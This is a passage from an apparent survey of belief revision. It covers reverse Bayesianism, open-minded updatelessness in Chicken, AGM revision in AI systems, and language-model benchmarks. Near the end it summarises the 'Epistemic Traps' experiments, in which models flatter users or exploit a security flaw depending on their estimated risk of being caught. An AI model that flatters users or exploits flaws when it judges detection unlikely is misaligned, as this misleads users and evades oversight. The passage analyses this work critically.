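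Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains responses to new ideas much less than responses to new evidence. Constraints on responses to new ideas are hard to justify because an agent can't plan its reaction to an idea it doesn't yet have. One possible solution is to treat the plan as a disposition, which an agent can have without knowing what will trigger it. A program has such dispositions, and another program may be able to predict them.

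Some philosophers hold that an agent's total evidence permits only one set of credences, perhaps the least opinionated set that fits the evidence. On this view the problem hardly arises, because the agent can work out its credences from scratch each time its awareness grows and doesn't need a rule connecting the new ones to the old. This would explain where the 0.25 in the buyer's case comes from, if someone can defend a unique method of setting credences.

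### Evidence about something new

An agent often first thinks of a possibility and learns something about it at the same moment. Piermont gives the example of a patient who may have disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The doctor calls to say that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that the patient's tests rule out C2. The patient had never assigned a probability to C2, so Bayes' rule doesn't apply directly.

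Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, requires that the patient could have reached his new credences in two steps. He first divides the credence in C between C1 and C2 however he likes, leaving the totals for A, B and C unchanged. Then he conditions on the news, which rules out C2. If he divides C equally, C1 and C2 each get 1/8, and removing C2 leaves A, B and C1 at 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A rises to almost 2/3 if he thinks nearly every case of C is C2, and stays close to 1/2 if he thinks hardly any case is. However he divides C, A remains twice as likely as B, because the news rules out no part of either.

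An observer can test whether the patient follows this rule without knowing how the patient divided C. The ratio between the probabilities of two old events may change only when the news rules out part of one of them, and the change must lower the relative probability of an event that has lost a part. For example, someone who preferred a bet on "A or B" to a bet on C before the call must still prefer it afterwards.

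In some cases the rule barely constrains the agent's new beliefs. Suppose the doctor says that all three diseases come in an inherited and an acquired form, and that this patient's is acquired. The news rules out some cases of every disease. If one case of A in a hundred is acquired, along with every case of B and C, the probability of A drops from 1/2 to about 1 per cent. Other proportions would make A nearly certain. The rule requires only that whatever had probability zero keeps it. Piermont regards such news as a paradigm shift and thinks it proper that the rule constrains beliefs so little. The buyer would face the same situation if the seller mentioned that it leases machines, since sellers with any cost and any bargaining habits might do that. The news would rule out part of each of the four worlds and could move the buyer to almost any view about p and q.

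Piermont's two steps resemble a defence of reverse Bayesianism that Steele and Stefánsson reject. In that defence, the new idea never changes the ratios between the old probabilities, and any change comes from a separate act of learning later. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial for the film example, where nobody tells the person anything, so the second step would be learning with no source. The defence is more natural for the patient, who did receive a message.

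Piermont agrees that the mere existence of a concept can be informative. In his example, a card player thinks an opponent is probably irrational because the opponent's play makes no sense under the rules. The player then discovers that the game has two variants. Without learning the rules of either, the player now thinks it much more likely that the opponent is playing the other variant well. The usual explanations of a surprising move, such as a slip, an unusual aim or irrationality, would not have led the player to that conclusion.

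### Testing the rule with urns

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested whether people keep the ratios between their old probabilities. In the first of two experiments, 344 students watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, and estimated the probability of each prize. The experimenters then revealed a second urn, emptied its 15 balls into the first and asked for new estimates. The new balls were worth 15 tokens for some participants and 375 for others. The experimenters had told some participants that the first urn held exactly two prizes and the rest that new balls might be added.

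Most participants had not expected an unknown prize. Before the second urn appeared, 327 of them, including 182 of the 193 who had been warned, gave the two prizes probabilities that added up to exactly 1, which left no probability for any other prize.

The table gives the change in the ratio between the two old estimates. A low p-value means that data like these would be unusual if the ratio did not tend to rise or fall. The p-values include a correction for running several tests.

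| Warned? | New prize | Participants | Average change in ratio | p-value | Kept the ratio exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 15 | 75 | 0.007 | 1.000 | 23 |
| No | 375 | 75 | −0.039 | 1.000 | 12 |
| Yes | 15 | 93 | 0.016 | 1.000 | 23 |
| Yes | 375 | 100 | −0.007 | 0.043 | 10 |

Participants lowered their old estimates by an average of between 0.075 and 0.136, and in three of the four groups the ratio did not tend to rise or fall. In the fourth group, 61 people moved it one way and 29 the other, though the average change was tiny. Becker and colleagues conclude that behaviour conforms remarkably well to reverse Bayesianism. That describes the averages better than the individuals, since only 68 of the 343 people in the table kept their ratio exactly, and the others' changes roughly cancelled out.

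In the second experiment, 174 students drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns, without knowing how many colours there were. After each draw they estimated the probability of every colour seen so far and of "any other". When a third or fourth colour turned up, the ratios between their estimates for the earlier colours again did not change significantly after statistical correction. Participants expected new colours less as they drew more marbles, but about a third still expected one after the last draw.

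The rule is most plausible for urns, because adding new balls doesn't change the old ones or give information about them. The experiments therefore can't show whether people would also keep their ratios in cases like the film or the surprise party. The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), adds a setting in which something completely different may have replaced the old world. There, participants eventually abandoned their old model instead of rescaling it.

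### Updateless policies in a game of Chicken

So far, the buyer has only had to form correct beliefs. If the seller can predict how the buyer will respond to a new idea, the seller may also choose which ideas to show the buyer.

*Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, studies this problem for agents with an updateless policy. Such an agent chooses the plan with the highest expected value under its prior, then follows that plan no matter what it observes. The paper's example is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. One driver, the predictor, moves first but can foresee exactly how the other driver, Alice, will respond to either move. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare.

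Once Alice has seen the predictor dare, swerving is clearly better for her. But if she would swerve at that point, the predictor will foresee it and dare, whereas if she is committed to daring whatever happens, the predictor will swerve and she will get 0. She therefore does better to choose a policy at the outset and stick to it than to choose the best action after each observation.

Now suppose there is also a "crazy" type of predictor, which dares regardless of Alice's policy. It needn't be irrational, since it might just have unusual preferences. Let c be Alice's prior credence that she faces this type.

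| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10c |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice should always dare if c is below 1/10 and be ready to swerve if it is above. The comparison uses her credence before the game. If she instead chose what was best after seeing a dare, she would swerve for any value of c and lose the benefit of committing.

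Awareness comes in when Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She commits to daring, fully expects the predictor to swerve, and then sees it dare. Her surprise prompts the thought that some predictors might dare regardless. (It might equally prompt the thought that her eyes have deceived her, but Macé and colleagues set that aside.)

A closed-minded agent ignores the new idea and keeps to its plan. This is sometimes disastrous and sometimes impossible, for example when the agent has just discovered a rule that forbids its planned action. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given what it is now aware of, and switches to whichever policy consistent with its past actions is best under that prior. Macé and colleagues call this ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness, where "ex ante" means from the standpoint of the start of the game.

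The agent is replacing its prior with a better-informed one and then evaluating whole policies again, rather than conditioning on the dare. If Alice divides her credence equally between the two types, c is 1/2, daring is worth −5 and she swerves. She might do better to think about what processes produce predictors and how often they would produce a crazy one. If that leads her to a c of 0.05, daring is worth −0.5 and she carries on. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't settle which value of c she should use, though her decision depends on it. The rule preserves the ratios between her credences in old hypotheses, and she had only one, that the predictor is normal.

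### Provoking the revision

A normal predictor can exploit an open-minded Alice. Suppose that thinking of crazy predictors would lead her to a c of 0.2. The normal predictor foresees that if it dares, she will think of the crazy type, revise her prior and swerve, so it dares. Alice gets −1 from an opponent that would have swerved if it had known she would ignore new ideas.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable when an adversary's best move is to expand the agent's awareness, and the agent then does worse against that adversary than it would have done under its earlier policy. The buyer could be exploitable in this sense. A seller might turn down a profitable offer of 60 just to make the buyer think of sellers that refuse any price below 80 on principle. The buyer would then raise its offer, even though this seller has no such principle.

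Alice can't escape exploitation without giving up expected value. After a dare, she can't tell which type she faces, so she must respond to both the same way. If the probability c of the crazy type is 0.2, daring gains her 1 against the normal type, which adds 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 on average. But she loses an extra 9 against the crazy type, which subtracts 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, so daring is worse by 1 overall. The only unexploitable policy has an expected value of −2, compared with −1 for the best policy under her new prior.

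An agent could be open-minded except where this would make it exploitable. Macé and colleagues also define this variant, but think it gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. In Alice's game, it would have her crash into every crazy predictor in order to win against the normal ones, even though she now thinks crazy predictors are too common for that to be worthwhile. If she accepts her new prior and refuses to follow a policy that is worse under it, she has to accept that normal predictors will sometimes profit.

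### Does this end commitment races?

In ordinary Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel first wins, because the other then has to swerve. Agents that see this have a motive to commit as early as they can, before thinking about much, which creates a commitment race. Macé and colleagues worry that early, highly capable AI systems might rush into updateless policies in this way while unaware of important possibilities, such as the other side having an unfamiliar idea of fairness.

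Open-mindedness makes hasty commitments less dangerous, but it may not stop the race to commit, because agents could still race to shape one another's priors. If others revise their priors whenever they see something new, an agent can gain by doing something new first. For example, it might adopt a bizarre strategy of punishing anyone who doesn't give way. Once the others notice, they have to give that strategy some prior credence. They may then find that the best policy would have been to give way, and do so.

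One reply is that an open-minded agent does no worse than an agent that had thought of everything from the start. An Alice who always had a c of 0.2 would also have been ready to swerve, and normal predictors would also have dared. Others can change an open-minded agent's policy only by showing it possibilities that it would have wanted to consider anyway. The agent can also keep thinking after it commits, whereas a closed-minded agent can't revise its policy to account for possibilities it overlooked.

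The comparison is fair, but it would also excuse giving in to ordinary threats. Someone who pays a blackmailer might have planned to pay if they had foreseen the threat, and a reputation for paying still attracts blackmailers. The reply also requires the agent to work out its new prior without being swayed by the event that prompted it. Suppose Alice's considered value for c is 0.05, which means she should keep daring, but the shock of an actual dare pushes her estimate up to 0.2. Normal predictors have then got her to abandon a commitment worth keeping.

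An agent may find it hard to separate the effect of its new concepts from the effect of its observations, since it has to imagine what it would have believed with all of its present concepts but none of its observations. This is especially difficult for mathematical claims, because an agent might first think of a claim when it sees a proof of it, and there is no accepted way to say what credence it should have had beforehand. Macé and colleagues treat the method for setting priors as an input to their theory and don't try to supply one.

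They also describe when an open-minded agent might want to stop considering new ideas permanently. A fixed policy takes less computation, and the agent may fear that new ideas will lead it to beliefs or preferences it now rejects. Other agents may also find a fixed policy easier to predict, which makes it a more effective commitment. This last reason gives agents a motive to stop considering new ideas early, as in the original race.

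### The cost of trusting a prior

Updatelessness is risky even for an agent that nobody is trying to exploit. An updateless agent does whatever looks best from its prior, so its policy can be no better than the prior allows. That prior will probably lack important hypotheses, especially about other agents. The agent can allow for missing hypotheses in its prior, but it has to stop adding to the prior at some point, probably long before it knows enough to commit itself permanently.

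Defenders can answer that an updateless agent should do at least as well as one that always updates, because it can choose a policy of learning and adapting whenever that has the higher expected value. But the agent calculates that expected value from the same prior. Before Alice has thought of crazy predictors, she is certain that a commitment to dare will earn her 0. If she suspects that seeing a dare might make her reconsider and swerve, she expects normal predictors to exploit this and leave her with −1. By her own calculation, she should give up anything up to 1 to make reconsidering impossible. If one predictor in five is crazy, she will then lose an average of 2 per game instead of 1, plus whatever she gave up.

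## How AI systems revise their beliefs in practice

Ranking every possible world, or calculating with a complete prior, takes more computing power than most programs have, so working systems take shortcuts. These shortcuts affect which beliefs they keep after an unexpected observation.

### Guessing a few possible worlds

A program that plays bridge can't consider every possible arrangement of the hidden cards. It can instead generate a few complete deals that fit what it has seen, and act as if one of them were real. *Sampling-Based Belief Revision* (Thielscher, 2016) analyses this method as a form of belief revision.

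The program keeps a fixed number of samples, each a complete state of the game, and believes whatever is true in all of them. When an observation contradicts some samples, the program discards those and generates replacements that fit the observation. If the observation contradicts every sample, the program replaces them all, so it never divides by zero.

In Thielscher's example, another player holds two of six outstanding cards. The program keeps two samples, and its generator produces possible hands in this order:

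| Order | Hand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of clubs, 3 of diamonds |
| 2 | 2 of clubs, 3 of hearts |
| 3 | 3 of hearts, 4 of diamonds |
| 4 | 2 of spades, 4 of diamonds |
| 5 | 2 of spades, 3 of hearts |
| 6 | 3 of diamonds, 4 of diamonds |

The program starts with hands 1 and 2. Both contain a club, so it believes that the player has one. Then someone leads hearts and the player doesn't follow suit, so the player can't have a heart. The program keeps hand 1 but replaces hand 2 with hand 4, which has no club, so it stops believing that the player has one. This violates vacuity, because "no hearts" was compatible with everything the program believed.

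The program's violation of Vacuity is a defect, although Goodman and Salow's example of a bag of red and black balls suggested that such violations can be reasonable. Nine of the 15 possible hands contain a club, so if all hands are equally likely, the probability of a club is 0.60. Ruling out hearts leaves ten possible hands, seven of which contain a club, so the probability rises to 0.70. The program gave up its belief that the hand contained a club just as that belief became more likely. It had formed the belief too easily, from two guesses.

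Subexpansion fails for a similar reason. After learning "no hearts", the program has hands 1 and 4. Adding "the player has the 3 of diamonds" would leave only hand 1, so the program would believe that the player has the 3 of clubs. But if the program learns both facts at once, it replaces hand 2 with hand 6 and does not believe this.

Thielscher proves that the method satisfies the other six AGM postulates. Closure and Extensionality hold because the program works with whole game states, so the wording of the news makes no difference. Success and Consistency hold because every sample must fit the news, and the program can find one if any exists. Inclusion holds because the program keeps every old sample that fits. Superexpansion holds because the program generates samples in a fixed order. If it accepts a sample after the news a, and b is true in that sample, it also accepts the sample after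 a and b together, since the extra condition can remove samples ahead of it but can't add any.

Thielscher also shows that an agent that satisfies these six postulates acts as if it had several rankings of worlds, with each world it considers possible at the top of at least one. It takes the nearest worlds under each ranking and pools them. With a single ranking, this is Grove's procedure.

The rankings come from the order in which the program generates its samples, which may be purely random. Two copies with the same beliefs and the same observation could therefore reach different conclusions by chance. A program that drew many samples in proportion to their probability and counted them would have a better basis for choosing, but only if its probabilities were sound. It still could not generate a state that its description of the game leaves out.

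### When one agent's surprise affects another

A bargaining program also needs beliefs about what the other side believes. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that must reason about a customer's state of mind to set a price. The paper represents all agents' beliefs in one Kripke model, a set of possible worlds with links from each world to the worlds each agent considers possible there. New information takes the form "agent a now believes φ".

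The multi-agent postulates adapt the eight AGM postulates to a setting with several agents, but constrain only the agents' beliefs about the world, not their beliefs about each other's beliefs. If the new information is compatible with what agent a believed, the other agents must keep their beliefs about the world. A further postulate prevents one agent's revision from making another agent's beliefs inconsistent.

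These conditions are weak when the news contradicts agent a's beliefs. Thielscher and Son prove that a version of full meet revision satisfies all of them, although it erases every agent's beliefs about the world before adding the news. If a refusal contradicted the buyer's beliefs, this method would also make the seller forget its own cost. Thielscher and Son consider it too drastic for practical use.

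Thielscher and Son propose two other methods, which leave the other agents' beliefs about the world alone and change each world that agent a considers possible separately. One does this for any news, the other only for news that contradicts a's beliefs. They state that both methods satisfy all the adapted AGM postulates, but counterexamples seem easy to find. For example, the buyer believes that the part is in the north warehouse, the south one or both, and then learns that the north has none. The vacuity postulate requires it to conclude that the part is in the south. The first method treats the news as a change in the world rather than a correction to the buyer's beliefs, so it empties the north warehouse in every world the buyer considers possible, including the one where the south was already empty. The buyer therefore can't conclude that the part is in the south.

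The second method handles that case but can violate Subexpansion. Suppose the buyer believes that the part is black, and that it is cheap if and only if it is in the north warehouse. If the buyer learns that the part is blue, and then adds that it is in the north warehouse, the buyer concludes that the part is cheap. If the buyer learns both facts together, the method changes the part's location to the north warehouse in every world the buyer considers possible, but leaves its price unchanged. The part is then cheap in some of these worlds and not in others, so the buyer has no view about the price.

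### Getting an ordering into a machine

*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) surveys the gap between the theory and working software. AGM revision is co-NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm is fast on every input. Approximations are faster but may violate the AGM postulates. The theory also gives programmers little guidance on which data structures to use, or on how to obtain an ordering of beliefs from users, data or experts. Almeida and Casals recommend revisiting programs from the 1970s and 1980s, such as truth maintenance systems, which record the reasons for each belief so they can find beliefs that have lost their support.

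Some researchers have attached such machinery to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. *BeliefBank* (2021) combines a language model with an explicit memory of beliefs and a solver that looks for the way of labeling beliefs true or false that maximizes the total weight of satisfied constraints. If the buyer's belief p had weight 3 and q had weight 2, the solver would give up q after a refusal. The weights represent entrenchment, so bad weights can make the solver give up the wrong belief.

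*Language Models with Rationality* (2023) reports that a similar layer, called REFLEX, raised the consistency of the system's beliefs from 85.7–88.2 per cent to 95.9–96.6 per cent across three sets of questions. A solver can therefore remove contradictions, but it may not always remove the false belief, since dropping either side of a contradiction makes the beliefs consistent.

What a language model has stored in its own network is harder to revise. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) points out that even for a simple new fact, it can be hard to specify what else should change, and that language models may not have coherent beliefs to revise. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a network compresses what it learns by reusing the same internal computations for many conclusions, so it may be unable to change one conclusion without affecting others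 that should stay the same.

*VAL-Bench* (2025) suggests that training data could supply an entrenchment ordering. Claims that texts rarely dispute, such as "vaccines are good for society", would be harder to give up than disputed ones. Researchers can't yet build this directly, because they have no way to measure contradiction between a network's internal representations. Even with such a measure, agreement among texts would be at best a rough guide to which belief is true, because people repeat some false claims without dispute.

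### Whether language models withdraw a contradicted conclusion

*AGM-Bench* tests how seven models' answers change across 2,400 artificial scenarios based on the AGM and Darwiche–Pearl postulates. All the models usually accepted new information and avoided contradictions. But they often dropped beliefs unrelated to it and violated the Inclusion postulate, which permits only beliefs that follow from the old beliefs and the new information together. Over several revisions, they also kept information that a later message had withdrawn. Models trained to reason at length, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on single revisions but got worse faster over repeated ones.

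An agent can lose unrelated beliefs without violating the eight AGM postulates. Full meet revision satisfies all eight, yet it discards almost everything when an observation contradicts the agent's beliefs. The benchmark also requires the agent to keep unrelated beliefs, which is sensible for an agent with work to do but has to be justified separately from the postulates.

*DeltaLogic* (2026) takes ordinary logic problems, makes a small change to one premise and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. The small models it tested failed in different ways. Some kept the old answer. Others switched to "uncertain", much as full meet revision would. A third group mostly revised correctly but sometimes declined to answer or changed an answer that was still right.

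*DERELAB* (2026) tests separately whether a model recognises that an update matters and whether it acts on it. For each update, the model labels the effect on a conclusion and answers whether the conclusion follows. The analysis covers between 9,029 and 11,682 such turns per model. Several models correctly labelled an update as weakening the conclusion but answered on the same turn that the conclusion still followed.

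By itself, this combination isn't irrational. A refusal weakened the belief p of the buyer with slight doubts, but left its credence at about 0.66. It is a mistake when the rules of the problem say that an exception cancels the conclusion, and *DERELAB* attributes the pattern to bias towards what the model already believed. The labels were also fragile. When the tasks departed from their standard order, the rate of correct labels for updates that went against the earlier conclusion fell sharply:

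| Model | Standard order | Changed order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.970 | 0.264 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.887 | 0.209 |
| Gemma-4-MoE | 0.732 | 0.288 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.803 | 0.414 |

An agent whose beliefs obeyed Extensionality would be less sensitive to presentation. However, these models are fairly small, and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 date from early 2025, so the figures may be weak evidence about the strongest systems in use now.

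*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on problems with a fixed list of hypotheses, which avoids most disputes about the right answer. In one task the model looks for a hidden rule, and in the other it looks for a fault in a circuit. After each message, a program works out exactly which hypotheses remain, so the researchers can check whether the model updated when it should, kept its beliefs when it should, and ignored irrelevant remarks. A program could not check the buyer that is certain of both p and q in this way, because logic allows the buyer to give up either belief.

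Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, found that models that sound consistent in conversation do not necessarily have consistent beliefs. Consistent-sounding answers are therefore weak evidence of consistent beliefs.

### Memories that outlive their reasons

Many agents built on language models save facts and conclusions between tasks. *Many Steps into One* (2026) measures the benefits and risks of saving conclusions. The model Qwen3-8B correctly answered 63 per cent of questions that required combining two facts, but only 19 per cent of those that required four. In tests where some of the facts changed over time, storing checked conclusions for reuse raised its accuracy from 37.9 to 64.8 per cent and reduced the number of calls to the model. But when the facts behind a stored conclusion changed, the memory still supplied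 the old answer.

The agent can monitor each stored conclusion and retire it after too many errors, but a good record can delay retirement. Suppose each correct answer adds a point, each error subtracts one, and the agent retires the conclusion at zero. If a conclusion was right 100 times before the facts changed, the agent will keep it through the next 99 errors. Capping the score shortens the delay. *Many Steps into One* also proves that any safe memory must, in the worst case, leave some share of questions to fresh reasoning.

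Kumiho, a commercial memory system, applies AGM theory to the same problem. *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes how it stores beliefs as short statements, linked to their evidence and to the conclusions that depend on them. Suppose the memory contains "the client prefers warm tones", and the agent learns that the client now prefers cool ones. Kumiho adds the new belief, marks it as replacing the old one, and follows the links to find decisions that may need review. The old belief stays in the archive, but the agent sees it only on request.

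Park proves that the design satisfies five of the basic AGM postulates (Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality) and two conditions that Hansson proposed for belief bases. Park deliberately rejects Recovery. Whether the design satisfies Superexpansion and Subexpansion remains open. The software passed all 49 automated tests of the postulates and conditions that Park claims it satisfies.

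Those tests show that the software follows its specification, but not that it picks the right belief to give up. The client's new preference replaces one old statement, so the choice is easy. A refusal conflicts with p and q together. In addition, p is a general rule about how the seller behaves, and Kumiho's formal results cover only statements about particular things. Park chose that restriction to keep the logic manageable.

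Park also reports scores on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, and on a harder version called LoCoMo-Plus. Kumiho scored 93.3 per cent on LoCoMo-Plus, against 45.7 per cent for the best published alternative. When the benchmark's creators repeated the test, Kumiho scored in the mid-80s, still a large lead. Park attributes the lead mainly to better indexing, summarising and selection of memories, so revision may have contributed little.

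*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that ordinary LoCoMo scores measure revision. It tests Nous, a memory system that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. On LoCoMo, Nous did little better than overwriting each old value with the latest one, because the conversations rarely contain contradictions. The scoring method made a much larger difference, as the same answers scored 59.97 points under a lenient language-model judge and 32.45 under a strict comparison of words.

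Nous should have more of an advantage when sources differ in reliability. It limits how far a message can shift a belief based on the message's source, which guards against planted information. A memory that overwrites old information with new would let one forged invoice erase ten genuine ones. Nous's approach is close to Stalnaker's requirement that a theory of repeated revision represent sources explicitly.

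*Belief Memory* (2026) describes a memory that keeps rival conclusions and shows them all to the agent when it has to decide. After a refusal, the buyer would see both "the cost is higher than I thought" and "the seller is holding out", and could ask a question before making another offer. But an agent can store a correction and still act on the old belief. *Operative Contexts* distinguishes what an agent has stored from the information that guides its behaviour.

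### What the "Epistemic Traps" experiments show

All these systems can revise their beliefs only within the possibilities they represent. *Epistemic Traps*, the February 2026 paper on agents that settle into error, argues that language models flatter users, invent facts and deceive because their model of the world is wrong.

In its model of flattery, an agent can agree with a user's mistake or correct it. Agreement earns a reward with probability s and correction with probability h. The agent wrongly assumes that these probabilities sum to 1, as if users rewarded either agreement or honesty. It estimates a single number θ, the chance that agreement pays, and takes the chance for correction to be 1 − θ. If the agent agrees a fraction x of the time, its estimate settles at

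θ = xs + (1 − x)(1 − h).

The agent prefers to agree if θ is above 1/2. Suppose s is 0.6 and h is 0.8, so honesty does better. Either habit still produces the evidence that supports it. An agent that always agrees finds that θ is 0.6 and goes on agreeing, while one that always corrects finds that θ is 0.2 and goes on correcting. If s is 0.2 and h is 0.4, the agent switches back and forth, because constant agreement gives θ = 0.2, which favours correction, and constant correction gives θ = 0.6, which favours agreement. Honesty is the sole stable habit only when h is above 1/2 and s is below it.

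The first experiment gave this choice to six models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. The researchers tested a grid of 100 combinations of s and h. Each run had 50 rounds, and the model could see its last ten choices and rewards. The models were mostly honest when only honesty earned high rewards, often kept choosing agreement when both actions did, and switched between the two most often when neither did.

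The theory could explain this result, but so could something simpler. A program that repeats an action after a reward and switches after a failure would, on average, change its action in one round out of ten if both rewards had probability 0.9, and in nine out of ten if both had probability 0.1. It would do this without making any assumptions about users. The experiment recorded only actions, so it can't show that the models made the false assumption. It also didn't train any model, so it is weak evidence about habits that models acquire in training.

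In the second experiment, a model could report a security flaw for 10 points or exploit it, gaining 100 if it escaped detection and losing 100 if caught. Here θ is the model's estimate of the chance of being caught. Exploiting the flaw is worth 100(1 − θ) − 100θ points on average, so reporting is the better choice when θ is above 0.45. The researchers gave the models one of three sets of instructions. "Overconfident" models exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when they were certain to be caught. "Pessimistic" models almost never did, even when there was no risk. "Conflicted" models exploited it less as the risk rose, but often didn't stop completely above 0.45.

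*Epistemic Traps* concludes that an agent's prior beliefs determine whether it behaves safely, whatever the real risk. But in its experiment, the prompts set those beliefs. The overconfident models were told to put the risk below 10 per cent, and their prompt added "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The pessimistic models were told to put it above 90 per cent. The experiment therefore shows that models can follow an instruction to ignore evidence, but not that they hold such fixed beliefs without one.

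The paper recommends designing agents that can't represent the beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. Like Makinson's screened revision, this helps only if the protected beliefs are correct. A designer may reasonably accept an agent that overestimates the risk of breaking into a system, since the error leads only to a missed opportunity. But this pessimism is a poor rule for forming beliefs, because the agent would be just as certain of danger if there were none.

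### Taking true evidence for a trick

A model can also keep a false belief without being instructed to. Google's Gemini 3 reportedly took proof of the current date for a trick, so it gave up the belief that the evidence was genuine and kept its belief about the date. Similarly, when the buyer considered whether the refusal was a forgery, it could have kept both p and q by concluding that it was.

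Suspicion of this kind is sometimes right, since people do try to deceive chatbots. The fault lies in how plausible the model found each explanation. People use a model for months or years after its training data end, so it should expect the date to be later than those data suggest. Suppose it nevertheless gave a later date a credence of only 0.05, and thought that one user in a hundred would forge such proof if the date were not later. By Bayes' rule, its credence in the later date should still have risen to

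0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.84.

To keep believing it is being tricked, the model would have to be far more certain of the date, or think forgery far more common, than its training could justify. It could check the date with a clock or a web search that the user doesn't control.
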